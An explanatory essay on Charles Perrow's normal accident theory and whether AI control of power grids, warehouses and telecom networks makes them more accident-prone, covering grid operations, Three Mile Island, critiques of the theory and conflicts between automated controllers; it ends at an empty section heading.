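# Normal accident theory and AI-managed infrastructure

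## What AI controls in power grids, logistics and communication networks

The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984 to explain why some technologies have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He attributed these accidents more to the way a system's parts connect than to bad parts or careless staff. Power grids, warehouses and communication networks already depend on heavy automation, and their owners are now adding software that derives its own rules from data. Whether this software makes these systems more prone to the accidents Perrow described depends first on what it does, which in 2026 is less than the phrase "AI-managed infrastructure" suggests.

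### How operators run a power grid

The wires of a grid store almost no electricity, so generators must supply what customers draw at every moment. The quantity that shows whether they are doing so is frequency, which operators hold near 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators cover the gap for a moment out of the energy of their own rotation, and they slow down. In the first instants the frequency falls at a rate of roughly

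df/dt = −f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power and S the combined rating of the machines that are running. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which those machines could deliver their full rated output from the energy of their rotation alone. If a 60-hertz grid with 60,000 megawatts of running machines and an H of four seconds loses 1,000 megawatts, its frequency falls by 0.125 hertz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would be half a hertz low after four seconds, about the level at which automatic devices in much of North America start cutting customers off.

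No person can diagnose a fault and act in four seconds, so machines handle the fastest responses. Protection systems disconnect equipment when measurements cross set limits, and they typically clear a short circuit on a high-voltage line in about a tenth of a second. Governors on the generators adjust fuel or steam valves over the next few seconds. A central program then sends new output targets to selected power stations every few seconds, and dispatch software recalculates the cheapest safe mix of generation about every five minutes. Human operators act over minutes. They reroute flows, call up reserves and, as a last resort, order blackouts in some districts to keep the rest of the grid running.

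Operators also prepare for equipment failures in advance. The basic rule, which engineers call N−1, is that the grid must survive the loss of any one major element. Control-room software simulates the failure of each important line, transformer and generator in turn, and if one of these failures would overload something else, operators change the power flows beforehand. After a real loss, they usually have about half an hour to return the grid to a state where it could survive another. The rule gives much weaker protection against several failures at once.

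Sudden losses of demand also upset the balance, by leaving more generation than the grid needs. Cuthrell (2026), in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, reported that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's bulk power system, had issued an alert at its highest level. In some of the events that prompted the alert, more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load disconnected within seconds. NERC warned that such disconnections can happen faster than operators can respond.

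### Advice, approval and closed-loop control

AI can have three roles in this arrangement. It can give advice, as when a model forecasts tomorrow's wind output and a dispatcher decides what to do about it. It can propose a specific action that takes effect only once a person approves it. Or it can run in closed-loop control, where the software's decisions take effect without a person approving each one. The boundary between advice and control is not always clear, because a forecast that goes straight into dispatch software changes how much power stations generate whether or not anyone has read it.

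Relays and governors have used closed-loop control for generations, and nobody approves each action they take. Engineers wrote their rules, and another engineer can read a relay's settings and tell what current will trip it. A learned controller, by contrast, is software whose rule for acting on a physical system was fitted to data or simulation.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest example. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages about 90 per cent of the electric load in Texas, describes it as learning by trial and error through rewards and penalties. Suppose the task is to run a large battery. At each step the program receives the state s (the charge level, the price, the frequency), picks an action a (charge, discharge or wait) and gets a number r, the reward, which might be the money earned minus a penalty for straining the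 battery. In Q-learning, one of the methods ERCOT lists, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The new state is s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate, and γ, a number below one, makes distant rewards count for less. After enough training steps, usually in a simulator, the program takes the action with the highest Q. When there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

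In this procedure, engineers choose the reward and build the simulator. They don't write rules such as "discharge when the frequency falls below a given value", so they have to test the finished program to find out whether it behaves that way. A grid controller will ignore anything important that the reward omits, and it will be fitted to the wrong network if the simulator differs from the real one. The second problem is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. Most designs freeze the program after training. A controller that keeps changing its own parameters in service is called an adaptive controller, and some adaptive controllers don't use machine learning.

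### What grid operators use

Grid operators have gone furthest with AI in forecasting. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses two machine-learning tools, one to forecast the charge held in the state's batteries and one to forecast the demand of large customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both cover the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps, and ERCOT updates them every hour. The main forecast averages seven fairly conventional models, and a neural network supplements it in some extreme weather. The forecasts serve as modest advice to staff, who read them in a web tool for analysing the market.

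The next item on ERCOT's list, a machine-learning tool to catch errors in the data that go into its dispatch software, is less mature. ERCOT is still developing it, though the same review elsewhere lists anomaly detection among the techniques "already deployed". These errors have caused most of ERCOT's pricing anomalies, and some could go undetected for more than six months under the present rule-based checks. Real-time optimization comes much closer to control, but here the review raises only the possibility that machine learning might speed up the calculation that finds a low-cost dispatch able to survive equipment failures. The calculation is now so slow that ERCOT has to limit how many cases it studies. ERCOT calls its adoption of AI slow, and blames this partly on models whose reasoning its engineers cannot follow. Scattered data, staff trained in power engineering and limits on the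 use of cloud computing also slow adoption.

Other American operators are in a similar position. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a survey from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), describes a pilot at the California Independent System Operator in which an assistant built on a language model reads outage reports and summarizes their likely effect for staff who otherwise sift them by hand. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, was preparing a tool for studying how new power stations would affect its network. Those studies take 18 to 27 months. The operator hoped to cut that time by up to 80 per cent, but this was its own projection, made before the pilots it planned for the winter of 2025–26. Applicants can still choose a conventional study.

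PJM coordinates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. After its own trials of AI, it saw enormous potential in the technology but did not expect to realize all of it "overnight" (*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

Older international evidence is consistent with this. A working group of CIGRE, an association of power-system engineers, surveyed 109 people in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023, 58 of them from system operators. For CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, the group then chose five uses based on maturity and interest: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, sorting alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and managing congested lines. The first four mainly inform people. In *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven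 Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), the group's convenor, Antoine Marot of the French grid operator RTE, concluded from a survey of 110 experts that operators would have to change how they do research and development before they could adopt AI faster and still test it properly.

Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous optimization, but that successful examples of closed-loop control exist. Their "notable case" is Entergy Louisiana, which uses smart-meter data to predict which neighbourhood transformers are close to failure so that crews can replace them first. This is predictive maintenance, and people do the work. They add that the system has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults, which would be closed-loop control if the report is accurate. However, the web address in the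 footnote for that figure leads to a story about the Southwest Power Pool's planning tool, so the case is weak evidence.

The same survey's table of commercial products includes "autonomous grid control", in which AI adjusts protection settings and responds to changes in frequency and voltage by itself. The example is a product from Tapestry, a Google project, and the reference is Tapestry's own website. A vendor's description does not show that any utility lets AI control its relays. Protection engineers seem to regard even narrower uses as new. IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection* lists neural-network detection of high-impedance faults under "emerging applications". These faults, such as a fallen line lying on dry ground, draw too little current for an ordinary relay to detect.

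The share of the grid under closed-loop AI control is small, and on the high-voltage network it is probably close to zero. This is an inference from the uses operators list and leave out, since neither ERCOT nor the Idaho survey gives a percentage, and most of the detailed evidence is American. The uncertainty is greatest at the edges of the network, where companies sell AI that dispatches home batteries, car chargers and other customer devices. Many thousands of batteries following the same model could affect the grid as much as a power station. The meter maker Itron is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, but Stewart and colleagues list voltage control on that platform only as a potential application.

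The slow pace also has commercial reasons. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for grid operators weighing AI, cites industry data in which 95 per cent of organizations across sectors report little or no measurable return on their AI investments.

### Warehouses and telephone networks

Logistics has gone further into closed-loop control, at least inside warehouses. Software assigns routes to the mobile robots that carry shelves across a fulfilment centre, and the robots follow them without a person approving each turn. In July 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and a learned model called DeepFleet to coordinate the robots' movements, which it said improved the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. The robots are certainly in service, but the 10 per cent figure is Amazon's own. A warehouse also differs from a grid because its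 managers can stop the robots and leave the parcels until later.

Mobile telephone networks have had closed loops for longer. Since 2008, standards for fourth-generation networks have included "self-organizing" functions that let base stations update their lists of neighbouring stations and shift traffic away from crowded cells without an engineer approving each change. Engineers wrote most of the rules these functions follow, so the functions are closed-loop control but not necessarily learned control. The newer Open RAN specifications allow learned programs to adjust radio equipment in loops as short as ten milliseconds, but they are not evidence of how many operators run such programs. In network operations, the documented role of language models is again advisory. Southern California Edison, an electric utility with its own communications network, gave its network engineers a chatbot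 that searches telecom manuals and helps them troubleshoot faults.

### The December 2025 guidance

Governments have begun to advise on how far AI control of infrastructure should go. On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as those in a power station or water works.

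The agencies classify uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard ranking of industrial equipment by its distance from the physical process. Level 0 holds sensors and actuators, level 1 the local controllers, level 2 the control-room systems for a single process and level 3 the supervision of a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Machine learning, mainly predictive models, typically sits at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the lower levels. The examples at level 1 are limited to lightweight, pre-trained models that some modern controllers run to spot anomalies, balance loads or help keep a process in a known safe state.

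CISA and its partners list ten risks, several of which bear directly on Perrow's argument. Models drift, becoming less accurate as conditions move away from the training data. Engineers may be unable to explain a model's decision, which lengthens recovery after a fault. Operators who rely on AI can miss what it misses and lose the skill of running equipment by hand, and false alarms add to their workload. AI also usually makes the whole system more complex. Under reliability, the agencies include an "increased risk of cascading failure due to tighter coupling of actions", which is very close to Perrow's own wording. They give no failure rates or incidents for these risks, so the list reflects the concerns of experienced agencies without establishing how often the problems occur.

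The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models can produce plausible falsehoods. For other kinds of AI, the agencies advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, set thresholds at which the system falls back to conventional automation or manual operation, and plan for the new failure states that adding AI "inevitably generates". Owners should also prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it a persistent connection into the control network.

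The guidance is voluntary, and part of it is hard to reconcile with how a grid works. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, yet much of their remedy is to add points where operators intervene. This can work for decisions that take minutes, but decisions made within seconds need an automatic fallback, with thresholds its designers choose in advance. The agencies' two worked examples don't address this problem because both concern predictive maintenance, where a wrong answer mostly means replacing a part too early or too late.

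## Perrow's argument that some systems are bound to have accidents

Tight coupling, the property behind the agencies' worry about cascading failures, is half of a theory that Perrow developed from a single accident. A US government commission asked him to help investigate the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. He had never thought about industrial accidents before then, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. Perrow came to think that neither of the usual explanations, a faulty machine or a careless operator, accounted for this accident.

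### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The reactor had two separate loops of water. The primary loop carried water at high pressure through the reactor core, where it picked up heat and radioactivity. It passed the heat to a secondary loop, whose water boiled and drove the turbine. If the secondary loop stopped, heat would build up in the primary one. An Ohio University *Book Review* of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* retells how this happened:

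1. About a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purified the secondary water. The leak probably caused a false signal, which stopped the pumps in the secondary loop, and the turbine shut down.
2. Emergency pumps started as designed but moved no water, because maintenance workers had closed the valves in front of them two days earlier and nobody had reopened them. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that showed this, and the operators took eight minutes to find out.
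3. Pressure rose in the primary loop. Control rods stopped the chain reaction, but the products of fission go on giving off heat for days. A relief valve opened to let the pressure out, and then it stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. The light was wired to the signal that told the valve to close, and it gave no information about the valve's actual position.

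All four failures occurred within thirteen seconds. The reactor was now losing coolant through a valve that its operators believed was shut. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons (about 120,000 litres), a third of the coolant.

High-pressure pumps came on to flood the core with cold water, but the operators then cut them back. They were watching the pressurizer, a tank in the primary loop that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water to absorb shocks. If the tank fills with water, a shock can burst pipes, and their training stressed that they must not let it fill. Its rising level suggested that the loop held too much water, but the core was boiling, and no instrument measured the water level there. Perrow (1981) wrote in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that the operators did what at least some experts had said they should do.

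Some readings did point to the real problem. About 32 minutes into the accident, water leaving the core was hotter than the thermometers' 700°F (370°C) limit, but the operators blamed failed instruments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. Hydrogen later exploded in the containment building and briefly raised the pressure to half the building's design strength. An operator testified that "we kind of wrote it off" as a possible instrument fault. The guess was reasonable because other instruments were failing. So many alarms were sounding that the staff had to switch some off, and at one point the computer printout was an hour and a half behind. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived in the control room worked out what was wrong. By then much of the core had been without water, and over half of it melted.

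The President's commission found that the major cause was inappropriate action by the plant's operators. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed and blamed the equipment design, the way it presented information, the procedures and the training. Perrow argued that three of the four failures had happened before and that operators could easily have handled any of the four alone, but could not handle them together because they interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. He restated this explanation in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal* (2001).

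Perrow used the terms "normal accident" and "system accident" for an accident in which several failures interact in a way that designers did not foresee and operators cannot grasp in time. Component-failure accidents, which are much more common, follow an anticipated sequence, as when a dam gives way and floods the valley below. By "normal" he meant that accidents are inevitable in some systems, not that they are frequent. He compared them to dying, which is normal for all of us although "we only do it once".

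### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow explained system accidents by two properties. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible sequences. He contrasted complex interactions with linear ones, which follow the planned order of production or are at least easy to see. If a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, the sequence is unplanned but still linear, because the crane driver can see what will happen next.

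Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999) describes a tanker accident of the complex kind. The *Dauntless Colocotronis* grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the wreck cut the hull just where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The two rooms had unrelated functions and were connected only by their closeness. The crew then sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil.

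Perrow listed eight signs of complexity, including closeness. Two others are parts that serve several functions, so that one part's failure affects all of those functions, and feedback loops, in which an effect alters its own cause. He also included controls that interfere with each other, processes that operators know only through indirect readings, and processes they understand only in part. The last two are interconnected subsystems and a shortage of substitutes for failed parts or absent people.

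A system's size does not determine whether it is complex in Perrow's sense. A system of 50 parts has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of parts and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 groups of three. If engineers understand all of these combinations and can see them at work, the system is linear however many parts it has. If one in a thousand of the groups of three can interact unseen, there are about 20 combinations that nobody has prepared for. Perrow therefore classed the production of fighter aircraft as linear, though it is far from simple. He also stressed that complexity is a matter of degree, and that most interactions are planned and visible even in the most complex systems.

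Tight coupling is the absence of slack in time, stock or substitutes, so a disturbance in one part reaches others before anyone can intervene. In a tightly coupled system, the work cannot wait, its steps must follow a fixed order, and only one method leads to the goal. There are few spare supplies, machines or people. Backups must be in place beforehand because staff will have little chance to improvise them. Three Mile Island was tightly coupled even by the standards of its industry, because its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other designs. Staff still found some room to improvise. They kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool a damaged core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

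### Where Perrow placed power grids

Perrow charted systems by their complexity and coupling. Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions are both complex and tightly coupled, which puts them in the accident-prone quadrant. Universities are complex but loosely coupled. Their decisions have unexpected consequences, but a dean can reverse a mistake, and another lecturer can take over a course. Assembly lines and most manufacturing are linear and loosely coupled. Dams are linear and tightly coupled, since a failure is easy to understand but impossible to contain.

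Power grids and rail transport are in the same quadrant as dams. Grids were already tightly coupled in 1984, like nuclear plants, so on Perrow's account new software, including AI, could make them accident-prone just by adding hidden interactions. The chart's nearest entry to logistics is the post office, which is linear and loosely coupled, so a parcel network would also have to lose its slack to become accident-prone. The chart does not include communication networks.

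Perrow placed these systems by judgement, and his placement of the grid is open to question. All the generators on a connected grid share one frequency, so a fault in one state can disturb equipment in another, which is a mark of complexity. But one power station can often replace another, which loosens the coupling. In his 1981 article, Perrow named electrical power distribution as a "fairly benign" system in which a normal accident could still do considerable harm.

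A system's complexity and coupling can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. By 2001 Perrow thought that almost all the systems that had started out complex and tightly coupled had become less complex or less tightly coupled.

### From unavoidable failures to unavoidable accidents

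The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment.
2. In an interactively complex system, some failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody anticipated, and the combination can defeat the safeguards.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the disturbance will spread before anyone understands it well enough to stop it.
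4. A system with both properties will therefore have a system accident sooner or later, however carefully people run it.

Much depends on "sooner or later". If the chance of a system accident in one plant in one year is p, and the industry accumulates N plant-years of operation, the chance of at least one accident is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose, for illustration, that p, the chance of a system accident at one plant in one year, is one in 10,000. Four hundred reactors running for 40 years make 16,000 plant-years, so P, the chance of at least one such accident, is about 80 per cent. An accident can therefore be very rare at each plant and still be likely across an industry. But the same arithmetic applies to any event whose probability is not zero, including component-failure accidents. If p were one in 100 million, an accident would still be inevitable given unlimited time, but it would be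 too unlikely in any realistic period to worry about.

Perrow's distinctive claim is that effort cannot keep lowering p. He believed that training and better equipment help up to a point, and that added safety devices create new interactions. This claim is empirical and could be wrong. Perrow calls high-reliability theory, which emphasizes training, learning and a shared commitment to safety, a "somewhat competing" view. Engineers who approach safety through systems theory also object, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* calls his theory "unnecessarily pessimistic".

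In 1981 Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, and he expected about sixteen more in the next five years. "Near accident" is too vague a category to score that forecast fairly. But no other American commercial reactor has melted its core since Three Mile Island, which suggests that the probability p was either low to begin with or fell as the industry changed its practice.

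Perrow's recommendations depend on both a system's place in the chart and how much harm it could do. If an accident could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, he wanted society to abandon the system, cut it back sharply or redesign it to be more linear and less tightly coupled. He saw no such need for universities, where surprises rarely hurt anyone.

### Who should decide when something goes wrong

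Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems place contradictory demands on their operators. When failures interact in unexpected ways, the operators closest to the equipment have the best chance of noticing what is happening, so they need the freedom to investigate and depart from standard procedure. But when disturbances spread fast, there is no time for discussion, and one operator's improvisation may upset a part of the system he cannot see. Those conditions require central command and rehearsed responses that staff carry out without argument.

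A system with only one of the two properties avoids this problem. A dam needs fast central decisions, and managers at the centre can make them well because its failures are easy to understand. The same would hold for a power grid if Perrow classified it correctly. A university can leave decisions to its departments because delays do little harm. A nuclear plant needs both central and local control, and Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organization to have both at once. He observed that risky systems usually leaned towards centralization, which he attributed to the preferences of designers and managers. He saw no clear remedy except a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

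### Warnings before the accident

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed Perrow's central example in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). He contrasted Perrow's technological explanation with one that traces major accidents to management failures, especially failures to pass on information.

Much of the record supports him. In September 1977 the same type of relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency water. According to the American Nuclear Society's *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, the two events were virtually identical for the first 20 minutes, until the Ohio shift supervisor realized what was happening and prevented any damage. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox then urged the company to warn its other customers. Their memo sat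 with the customer-service side for months, until a manager met by chance at the water cooler said something to the effect that there was no problem. Separately, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, described how a rising pressurizer level could lead operators to starve the core of water. The regulator had his report sixteen months before the accident.

Perrow knew all this in 1981 and responded to it. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and only hindsight showed which of them mattered. Some of Babcock & Wilcox's own experts had feared that the proposed instruction would cause the opposite accident by overfilling the pressurizer. The company issued the instruction anyway after Three Mile Island. It proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company replaced it with one closer to the original. An operator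 also has to know what kind of leak he is facing before he can apply the right instruction.

Perrow's answer is a persuasive defence of the operators but a weaker defence of the theory. Michelson had foreseen the interaction, so the accident was not strictly unforeseeable. Perrow can still claim that an organization with thousands of warnings will overlook some of the important ones. That is plausible, but it is about how information is handled, and a better method of sorting reports might help without any change to the reactor. Perrow's later writing weakens the example further. In a 2001 entry, he described the typical system accident as one in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, but he also remarked that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

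The Davis-Besse incident does support Perrow's argument about coupling, because similar failures ended without damage when there was more slack. The plant was running at only about nine per cent of capacity, so its core produced far less heat and the supervisor had more time to think.

### How few accidents fit

In an earlier paper, *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Hopkins argued that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents. Perrow largely agreed. He reviewed the best-known disasters since his book first appeared, among them the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl explosion and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. He concluded that none was truly a system accident and that in each case designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes.

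This concession is important because these are the disasters that make people fear complex technology. Perrow attributed them to pressure to produce, investigations that protect the powerful, and companies' ability to leave the public with the consequences of failure. He also welcomed the work of the political scientist Scott Sagan, who had added group interests and the limits of human reasoning to the theory after studying near misses with American nuclear weapons. Hopkins replied that such additions replace the theory instead of expanding it. He has a point, because the more conflicts of interest explain an accident, the less complexity and coupling explain it. Perrow can still say that system accidents are the ones that would remain if everyone did their job properly, but so far they have caused a small part of the harm.

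Perrow himself identified another limit to his theory after the year 2000. Many people had feared that computers unable to handle the new date would cause failures around the world. Repairs beforehand prevented most of them, and those that did occur, in cash machines, traffic lights and numerous power plants, stayed isolated. Perrow inferred that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that his theory suits single systems such as a plant or an aircraft better than loose webs of separate systems, where people can improvise ways around a failure. National infrastructure combines both. The generators on a grid are physically locked together, while the firms that depend on the grid can sometimes switch to diesel or wait.

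### Attempts to measure the two dimensions

Hopkins also complained that Perrow defined his concepts poorly and gave no criteria for measuring them. This allows circular reasoning, since an analyst who already knows that a plant exploded can easily judge it complex. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, noted that critics still find the field's core concepts imprecise and that its main arguments have hardly changed in years.

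Few researchers have tested normal accident theory, as Frederick Wolf observed in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), and his own tests are the best known. Sammarco (2005) describes his method in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with nodes where operators monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of complexity representing the largest number of states the refinery could be in. Even ten control points that can each read low, normal or high have 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. He found that refineries that were both highly complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

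Perrow would have predicted this result, and he welcomed Wolf's work, but it supports his theory less strongly than it seems to. Wolf counted releases, fires and explosions of every kind, and many of them may have been ordinary component failures. His index also rises with the number of units and pipes, and a refinery with more pipes has more places to leak. The correlation alone cannot separate the effect of hidden interactions from the effect of size, a distinction Perrow insisted on.

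Wolf's results on coupling may be more useful to people who run infrastructure. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), he examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link (p = 0.01) between a refinery's resources and how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. He suggested that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the physical process. If so, some of the slack that Perrow thought a technology ruled out is missing because its owners chose not to pay for it.

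Sammarco, an engineer who worked on mine safety, tried to measure complexity in software. He drew each program as a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which others, and one of his 15 measures was the number of independent paths through it:

V = L − K + 2

L is the number of arrows and K is the number of variables. Four variables in a chain have three arrows, so V is 1. With seven arrows among the same four variables, V is 5. V comes closer to Perrow's idea than a count of components, which would be the same for both systems. Sammarco then had 32 people operate more and less complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. They found the more complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, and five of the 15 measures correlated with their ratings. The experiment supports Perrow's claim that complexity confuses operators. It doesn't show whether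 that confusion leads to disasters, because it recorded people's impressions of a harmless system and involved no accidents.

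## The case that AI control makes infrastructure more accident-prone

Perrow's chart has no entry for AI. Four papers published between 2018 and 2023 applied his theory to AI, and the current argument about infrastructure starts from them. Their arguments rest mostly on general properties of AI, such as its opacity and speed. Later research describes more precisely how automatic controllers could disturb one another, and work from 2025 and 2026 partly quantifies the danger.

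### Four papers that applied Perrow's theory to AI

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) argued that AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions. They are complex because many of their algorithms are opaque, so after a failure it may be unclear whether the fault lay in a sensor, the training data or a malicious input. They are tightly coupled because networked software can act faster than a nuclear plant, which may leave a supervisor no time to stop an error. Maas also argued that developers and operators have goals besides safety, such as meeting a deadline or keeping a design secret, and that competition encourages them to deploy barely tested systems. He thought it plausible that many uses of AI are even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

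Maas also made two exceptions, and both apply to infrastructure. First, the danger is smaller where the AI's decisions are only loosely tied to physical outcomes, because people have time to catch mistakes. Most of the forecasting and advisory tools that grid operators use today fit this description. Second, he thought that everyone involved in critical infrastructure shares an interest in safe operation, which could lead even rivals to exchange lessons. His most serious warnings are about warfare and cyberspace, where neither exception holds.

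Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, argue that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, which leads to more normal accidents. Their technical evidence is the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, some of which ran steadily for long periods, suddenly began to oscillate and then settled down again. Simpler controllers with fixed rules did not have this problem. These cases show that a more advanced controller can introduce a new kind of failure, but they leave open whether such failures outnumber the ones the controller prevents.

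In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) classed the AI of their day as complex but loosely coupled, like Perrow's universities, because few products fed one model's output into another. They expected the coupling to tighten as companies connected models to each other and to machinery. For example, if a self-driving car took instructions through a language model, they suggested keeping the coupling loose with a screen that asks the driver to confirm each operation.

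Their prediction looks right for AI in general. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov 2025), a December 2025 study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, treats AI agents that work with one another as a current development. The prediction has not yet come true on the high-voltage grid, because most AI there still provides information to people.

Bianchi and colleagues also added two properties to Perrow's framework, availability and incompleteness. They use "availability" to mean that almost anyone can obtain and run a model, whereas very few people can build a reactor. They use "incompleteness" to mean that models have limited accuracy and may fail on data unlike their training data. They credit the point about unfamiliar data to Chan, whose workshop paper *Loss of Control* (2021) had also applied normal accident theory to AI.

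Both properties affect the chance of an accident, though neither changes a system's place in Perrow's chart. Incompleteness makes individual failures more frequent, and availability increases the number of systems in which failures can combine. Availability matters more for home batteries and car chargers, for which many firms can supply software, than for the high-voltage grid, where regulated companies decide what to connect.

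The main weakness of these papers is that they tend to treat AI as a system in its own right. Perrow classified whole installations, so GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which Bianchi and colleagues cite as a sign of complexity, are weak evidence of how complex the system using the model is. The same forecasting model could be harmless in a planning office and dangerous if it controlled a relay. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts Perrow's account as a basis for studying organizations but adds that applying it to a particular AI deployment "requires an account of the relevant interactions". In infrastructure, the main candidates for these interactions are controllers that act on the same quantity, devices that respond to the same signal, and optimization that uses up spare capacity.

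### Controllers that act on the same quantity

Suppose that two companies each install a controller to correct the voltage on the same stretch of network. Each controller measures the deviation from the target, x, and pushes back by 1.2x. If only one of them is running, the next deviation is

x − 1.2x = −0.2x

A deviation of 100 units becomes −20, then 4, then −0.8, and soon disappears. If both controllers respond to the same measurement at the same moment, the next deviation is

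x − 1.2x − 1.2x = −1.4x

Now 100 becomes −140, then 196, then about −274, and the swings grow until a protection system disconnects something. Each controller would pass any test its maker ran on it alone.

If n controllers each cancel k times the deviation, every step multiplies the deviation by 1 − nk, and it dies away only if nk is between 0 and 2. With k at 0.9, the system is stable with one or two controllers but unstable with three. An operator could therefore add controllers one at a time, see no serious trouble with the first two, and wrongly conclude that a third would be safe.

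Power engineers solved this problem for generators long ago by giving each governor a set share of the correction. The same remedy works here, because two controllers that each cancel 0.6 times the deviation behave like one that cancels 1.2 times. But engineers have to know that both controllers exist and how strongly each responds. They can look up the response of a conventional controller, but they usually have to estimate a learned controller's response from tests, and it may vary with conditions.

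Open radio network specifications let a telephone company run control programs from several suppliers, known as xApps, on one controller. Some xApps steer traffic between cells, some save energy and some divide capacity among groups of users. According to *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025), xApps operate as independent agents, and conflicts between them can degrade performance and disrupt the network.

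*Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2024) distinguishes direct conflicts from indirect ones. Two programs conflict directly when they try to change the same setting, and engineers can identify this overlap before installing either one. Programs conflict indirectly when they change different settings that affect the same measure of performance, and engineers cannot always anticipate these conflicts. For example, an energy-saving program might reduce the power of a quiet cell just as a traffic program sends more phones there because it is quiet. This kind of interaction is close to what Perrow meant by complexity.

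The specifications forbid untrained xApps and require suppliers to train and validate each model offline, but *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) points out that validated xApps can still conflict when they run together. The industry's procedure for resolving conflicts selects one action and blocks the rest, but *xApp Distillation* (2024) notes that this procedure is not used after xApps trained by reinforcement learning take indirectly conflicting actions.

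Engineers have other remedies. *xApp Distillation* cites an experiment in which programs that shared their actions during training had better throughput and packet-drop rates than programs trained separately. *PACIFISTA* (2024) describes a tool that predicts from each program's statistical behaviour whether it will conflict with others and how severely. If such tools are accurate, they turn some unfamiliar interactions into familiar ones, which in Perrow's terms makes the network more linear. The harm studied in this research is mostly poor service, and the 2025 study tested its method on simulated data. The research is therefore good evidence that separately built controllers interfere with one another, but much weaker evidence that the interference causes serious accidents.

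### Devices that respond to the same signal

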